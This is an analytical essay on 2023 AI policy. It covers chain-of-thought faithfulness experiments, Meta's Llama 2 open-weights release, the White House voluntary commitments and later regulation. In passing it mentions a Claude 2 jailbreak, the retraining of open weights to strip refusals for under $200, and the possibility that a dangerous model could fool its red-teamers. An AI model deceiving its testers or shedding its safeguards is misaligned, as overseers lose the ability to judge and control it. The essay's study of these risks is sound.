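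In one version the model wrote and answered these smaller questions in a single run. In the other, called factored decomposition, it answered each one separately, without seeing the original question, and then combined the answers. That makes it harder for a misleading remark in the original question to influence every step.

| Method | Correct answers | Sensitivity to cut reasoning | Sensitivity to inserted mistakes | Change in accuracy with misleading cues |
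|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 86.0% | 10.8 | 9.6 | −11.3 points |
| Smaller questions, single run | 85.6% | 11.7 | 28.7 | −16.0 points |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8% | 20.5 | 33.6 | −3.6 points |

Factored decomposition lowered accuracy by about four points, but it made the model's answers depend far more on its reasoning and made them much harder to bias. Greater dependence on the reasoning doesn't protect answers from bias by itself. In the single-run version, answers depended more on the written steps than in ordinary chain of thought, but misleading cues did more harm, presumably because they had already affected those steps.

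Mowshowitz called this "an odd tradeoff". When he asked Google's Bard why anyone would want it, Bard replied that a medical system should follow the opinions of human experts even if that made it somewhat less accurate. He wrote that as a patient he would rather have the more accurate system. But he thought the tradeoff might make sense if faithful reasoning prevented the worst mistakes, even if it allowed more small ones. In that case, he argued, developers were training models on the wrong target, because feedback that only marks answers right or wrong ignores how bad the wrong ones are. Radhakrishnan and colleagues counted correct answers without weighing the seriousness of the errors, so their results don't show whether faithful reasoning prevents the worst ones.

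### What Meta released

On 18 July Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download, in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta trained the models on 2 trillion tokens of public text, 40% more than the first Llama. Each size came as a base model, trained only to continue text, and as a chat model, which Meta trained further on example answers and then with repeated rounds of RLHF.

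Meta's safety work on Llama 2 included safety-specific training data and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour. Human raters also judged the chat models' answers to about 2,000 hostile prompts. Touvron and colleagues warned that the rating standards probably favoured their own models, and that they had tested only in English. Meta held back a 34-billion-parameter version because there had not been enough time to red-team it.

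Llama 2 was the best open model on most of the tests Meta ran, but it was well behind the leading models. The 70-billion-parameter base model scored 68.9% on MMLU, against 70.0% for GPT-3.5 and 86.4% for GPT-4. It trailed GPT-3.5 by more in coding, scoring 29.9% on HumanEval against 48.1%.

The licence allowed commercial use, but a company whose products already had more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for permission. That clause limited access to Llama 2 for Meta's largest rivals, but it did not address misuse by smaller companies or individuals.

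### The argument over open weights

Five days before Meta released Llama 2, Mowshowitz urged his readers not to use Threads, the company's new rival to Twitter. He expected Meta to train models on their posts and release the models "without having done almost any alignment work or safety checks at all", and he called its AI division "a menace that could kill us all". After the release, he listed Llama 2 in *AI #21* under his regular heading "No One Would Be So Stupid As To".

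His prediction about safety checks was too harsh, since Meta red-teamed Llama 2 and delayed the 34-billion-parameter model. But open release makes such work easier to bypass. Anthropic could change Claude 2 or block a user after the July jailbreak because the model ran on computers it controlled. Meta can't recall downloaded copies of Llama 2, and anyone who has one can retrain it to drop its refusals. People could also skip the retraining and use the base models, which Meta published without safety tuning.

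By the autumn of 2023, researchers working with Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, had reversed the safety tuning of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. They reported that the model kept its general abilities.

Mowshowitz had accepted the release of Claude 2, even though he knew users would break its rules, because it was too weak to be very dangerous. Llama 2 was weaker still, so by the same reasoning it was not a serious danger in itself. His case against Meta therefore depends on later models, and on whether a company in the habit of publishing weights would stop before its models became dangerous.

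Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, did not expect that problem to arise. In a debate that Mowshowitz discussed that month, LeCun agreed that language models would be unsafe if they reached human level, but predicted that they would not get there and that developers would soon abandon them. Mowshowitz found most of this reasonable, except the prediction that developers would abandon language models. Language models still underlie the leading systems in late 2026, so Mowshowitz was right on that point.

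Meta gave other reasons for openness besides LeCun's forecast. Touvron and colleagues argued that outsiders could not easily study the costly final stage of training, which turns a base model into a safe and useful assistant, because companies kept it secret. They hoped that publishing their methods and models would let others reproduce and improve on the work. Releasing the models would also save others the cost of the initial training, which had taken 3.3 million hours of processor time.

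Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the security argument for open models in an open letter in July 2024. He expected them to be safer because more people could examine them. He also thought that hostile states would probably steal closed models anyway, and that large institutions with capable AI could hold off smaller attackers. His point about theft is fair, but stealing a model is still harder than downloading one.

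### What followed

Research on chain of thought is good evidence for Meta's case for open release, because it includes two studies that could not have been done through an ordinary chat website. Bentham and colleagues could not repeat Anthropic's experiment on Anthropic's models, because the company offered outsiders only one size and the method required them to intervene while the model was writing. They used Llama 2 instead and found a serious flaw in a safety measure. Xin, an independent researcher, tested 25 open models on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, rewriting their reasoning partway through.

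Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers with links to the military had built an intelligence tool on an early Llama model. Meta replied that its terms prohibited military use, but it had no practical way to enforce them. This misuse falls far short of the catastrophe Mowshowitz feared, but it shows that a licence can do little once the weights are public.

Meta became more cautious about open releases. In July 2025, a year after publishing a letter in praise of open source, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that the company would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He came close to conceding Mowshowitz's main point, that openness becomes harder to defend as models become more capable.

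Other developers have kept publishing capable models, and one has tried a safeguard that is harder to undo than a trained refusal. Moonshot, a Chinese company, removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it released in November 2026. Users can't unlock knowledge the model never acquired, although they may be able to teach it to the model.

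## 21 to 27 July: the White House voluntary commitments

On 21 July 2023, three days after it released Llama 2, Meta promised the White House that it would protect its unreleased model weights. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection (a chatbot start-up), Microsoft and OpenAI made the same promise. The promise was one of eight commitments President Biden announced that day. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the full text.

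| Commitment | What a company had to do | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Testing | Have staff and outside experts red-team major new models | Whether the company describes its tests, but not how thorough they were |
| 2. Sharing information | Set up or join a forum for safety standards and practices | Membership, but not what members tell each other |
| 3. Protecting unreleased weights | Restrict access, watch for insider threats and store the weights securely | Almost nothing without the company's help |
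| 4. Reports of flaws | Offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who find weaknesses | Whether the scheme exists and covers AI |
| 5. Marking AI-generated sound and images | Add a watermark or a record of origin, and provide a tool that detects it | Whether the mark and the tool work |
| 6. Public reports | Publish each significant new model's limitations, safety tests and effects on society | Whether the report exists and covers these topics |
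| 7. Research on societal risks | Support safety teams, privacy and the protection of children | Very little, because there is no minimum |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | Support work on problems such as cancer and climate change, and educate the public | Very little, for the same reason |

The testing commitment lists what companies must examine: help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, the use of tools and physical systems, self-replication, and societal harms such as bias. It doesn't set a standard for passing. The fifth commitment is more precise because it requires the mark on AI-generated content to identify the service that made it, but the commitment leaves out text. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary for the research group GovAI, Ee and O'Brien warned that this left a gap for written disinformation.

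Commitments that mention particular models apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". GPT-4 and Claude 2 were among the examples of that frontier, so these commitments covered no model then available. It is unclear whether "current" meant July 2023 or the date of each later release. If it meant the latter, these commitments would never cover the models of a company that always stayed slightly behind the leader.

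The companies intended to keep their commitments until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. The commitments included no penalty for violations, no inspector and no deadline for showing compliance.

### What Meta would have had to do

Llama 2 was well behind GPT-4, so the testing commitment would not have covered it even if Meta had signed before releasing it. If the commitment had applied, Meta would have had to examine everything on the list, including self-replication, and bring in outside experts. Meta had already red-teamed the model, so the commitment might have broadened the tests without changing the decision to release the model.

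The commitment on weights would have changed even less. It protects weights from theft and leaks only until the company chooses to publish them. The White House's shorter fact sheet called for companies to release weights "only when intended and when security risks are considered", a condition missing from the full text.

Kahn (2023), in *There may be less to Meta's White House A.I. pledge*, asked Meta how the promise fitted with its support for open models. A spokesperson repeated Meta's case for openness and said the company had tested Llama 2 with help from "select external partners". Kahn expected Meta to publish future models too and say it had considered the risks. The first Llama's weights had leaked from the researchers Meta shared them with, and Kahn thought another such leak would clearly violate the pledge. That is doubtful, because the first Llama was not ahead of the industry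 frontier either.

The commitments would have covered a successor to Llama 2 that was stronger than GPT-4. Meta would have had to red-team it, protect the weights until release, publish a report and reward outsiders who found flaws. It could then have published the weights regardless of the test results. Ee and O'Brien noted that the commitments did not specify how red-team results should affect a release, or whether outside experts would get to test the final version. Rewards for finding flaws are also less useful once the weights are public.

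### Six good promises out of eight

Mowshowitz called the agreement "excellent news" in *AI #22*. He judged six commitments very good, one slightly worrying in its emphasis and one empty talk, and considered this "an amazing batting average" for a government announcement.

Mowshowitz urged readers not to overlook the commitment on model weights, which he hoped would lay the groundwork for one day forbidding Meta to release them. He thought sharing information was plainly good. Companies would want bounties anyway but could easily neglect them, so he liked the idea of a checklist that they had to answer to the White House for. He noted that most of the companies already published reports on their models. He thought watermarks would do little to prevent extinction but were worthwhile against fraud. His one worry was that they would help companies keep AI-generated text and images out of future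 training data, and so build more capable models.

Mowshowitz was worried by the emphasis of the seventh commitment, which stressed bias and privacy without mentioning extinction. He did not think work on either kind of risk had to come at the expense of the other. He dismissed the eighth, on society's greatest challenges, because he thought companies able to cure cancer safely would do so without promising to.

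The testing commitment pleased Mowshowitz more than he had expected, mainly because it covered self-replication and the control of physical systems. He would have added self-improvement, automated planning and manipulation. But he wrote that the commitment fell several levels short of the enforcement it needed, and elsewhere in the post he agreed with the AI researcher David Krueger that red-teaming can't establish the safety of a system that might cause extinction. A model that dangerous might also be able to fool its testers, though tests can still give a company a reason to stop.

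The commitment also left open who would choose and pay the outside experts. Mowshowitz did not raise this in his verdict, but he discussed the same problem in his advice to people funding safety research. He was wary of AI companies paying for evaluations of their own models, and compared this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the companies whose products they rated.

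Mowshowitz wanted the commitments to lead to much stronger measures, and wrote that the world was still far from limits on computing power or anything else that might be enough "to keep us alive". He also regretted that China was not among the 20 countries the administration had consulted. Jeffrey Ladish, a safety researcher whose comments he passed on, wanted companies to decide in advance how they would respond if red-teamers found a capability that threatened humanity.

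### Why cheap talk might help

Mowshowitz was more guarded about the commitments in August, on the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta*. He said they "don't really mean anything" yet, because they had no enforcement and few concrete details. He still thought people undervalue nonbinding statements. A public promise gives managers something to point to when shareholders or directors ask why the company is spending money on safety.

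It could also help with antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Companies that agree to delay a dangerous model might be accused of collusion, and Mowshowitz thought that a joint promise made with the White House's approval removed that problem. Ee and O'Brien claimed more cautiously that the endorsement might ease such concerns when companies share safety information. Their claim is safer, since the White House can't suspend antitrust law by endorsing an agreement.

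The administration described the commitments as "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and said that new laws and enforcement would have to follow. A voluntary agreement was attractive because the companies could start at once while Congress debated. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security also called it a valuable first step, provided that binding regulation came next (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

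The economist Robin Hanson speculated that the agreement would instead relieve the pressure to act, because politicians who felt that something had to be done could now say that they had done it. Mowshowitz disagreed, replying that voluntary agreement prepares the way for law.

Kahn objected that the commitments did nothing about models already on the market, which people could use to write malware or misinformation. He added that companies were already doing much of what they promised, and that if they stopped, the administration could do little except shame them in public. These objections had little to do with extinction. Mowshowitz agreed about the lack of enforcement but, as with Claude 2, worried much less about models already available.

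### The Frontier Model Forum

On 26 July, five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. Its four aims were to advance safety research, identify good practices, share knowledge with governments and researchers, and support uses of AI against problems such as cancer. This largely met the second commitment, which asked companies to set up or join such a body.

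Mowshowitz thought it might be "exactly what we need", but could not yet tell whether it was just talk. The founders promised an advisory board, a charter and a working group, and he pointed out that this would describe almost any industry organisation. He welcomed the focus on frontier models but was concerned that the announcement did not mention extinction.

Amazon, Inflection and Meta signed the commitments but were not among the founders of the Frontier Model Forum. Meta's absence mattered most, since it was the signatory most committed to publishing model weights. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024.

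### Scoring the companies

Eight more companies signed in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House also changed the scope that month to cover models more powerful than the company's own best model. Under that wording, a successor to Llama 2 would be covered if it was more powerful than Llama 2, even if it was less powerful than GPT-4. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

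Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what all 16 companies had done. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They then searched for evidence in material the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company on each question, agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

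The average score was 53%. The original seven averaged 69%, against 44.6% for the September group:

| July 2023 signatory | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Amazon | 66.7% |
| Meta | 66.7% |
| Inflection | 36.7% |

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. This is only weak evidence that the Forum helped, because its members were large companies that had signed early and had more to publish.

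The weakest results were on protecting model weights, the commitment that Mowshowitz had told readers not to overlook. Eleven companies, including Meta, scored zero, and no company met all three tests. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure can be right, because the other five companies each met at most two tests, for a combined maximum of 10 of the 48 available points, or 20.8%.

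Half the companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Mowshowitz had predicted that companies could easily neglect this, and a White House checklist did not prevent it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every listed risk, and only those two had arrangements to share non-public information with the government.

High scores can also mislead. Companies averaged 92.2% for marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because those that made no models for generating them passed automatically. The eight that did make such models averaged 83.9%. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material.

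A low score shows only that a company had published no adequate evidence. The companies had promised public reports under just one of the eight commitments, and they have good reason to keep some security measures secret. The study also can't show that the commitments changed anything, because it doesn't establish what the companies would have done without signing. Its strongest finding is that, 17 months after the first signatures, outsiders could not tell whether companies were keeping several of their promises.

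### From promises to law

Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results and describe how they protected the weights, which made parts of the first and third commitments legally binding. That counts against Hanson's prediction, at least in the short run. But Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, while the voluntary commitments remained.

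The Trump administration later returned to voluntary agreements. In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to create a system for reviewing frontier models, and on 4 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies agreed to it at the White House. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the government would keep the details private. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), even much of the industry did not know which models the system covered or which "trusted partners" would get early access to them. The 2023 commitments were vague but public. Government review may do more for safety than a promise to test, but outsiders can't judge it without knowing the rules.

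The European Union has gone furthest towards enforcement. The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026) that the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The White House commitments carried no fines, but under the EU rules a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

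The US still has no comparable federal law. In *AI #22*, Mowshowitz went through the AI bills before Congress and found little that mattered. Most would have commissioned reports, appointed people to study the subject or banned things of minor importance. The proposals of late 2026 are much stronger. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three bills, none of which had become law as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

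Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so companies could no longer release models regardless of test results. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Of these proposals, that limit is the closest to what Mowshowitz wanted in 2023, though most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start.
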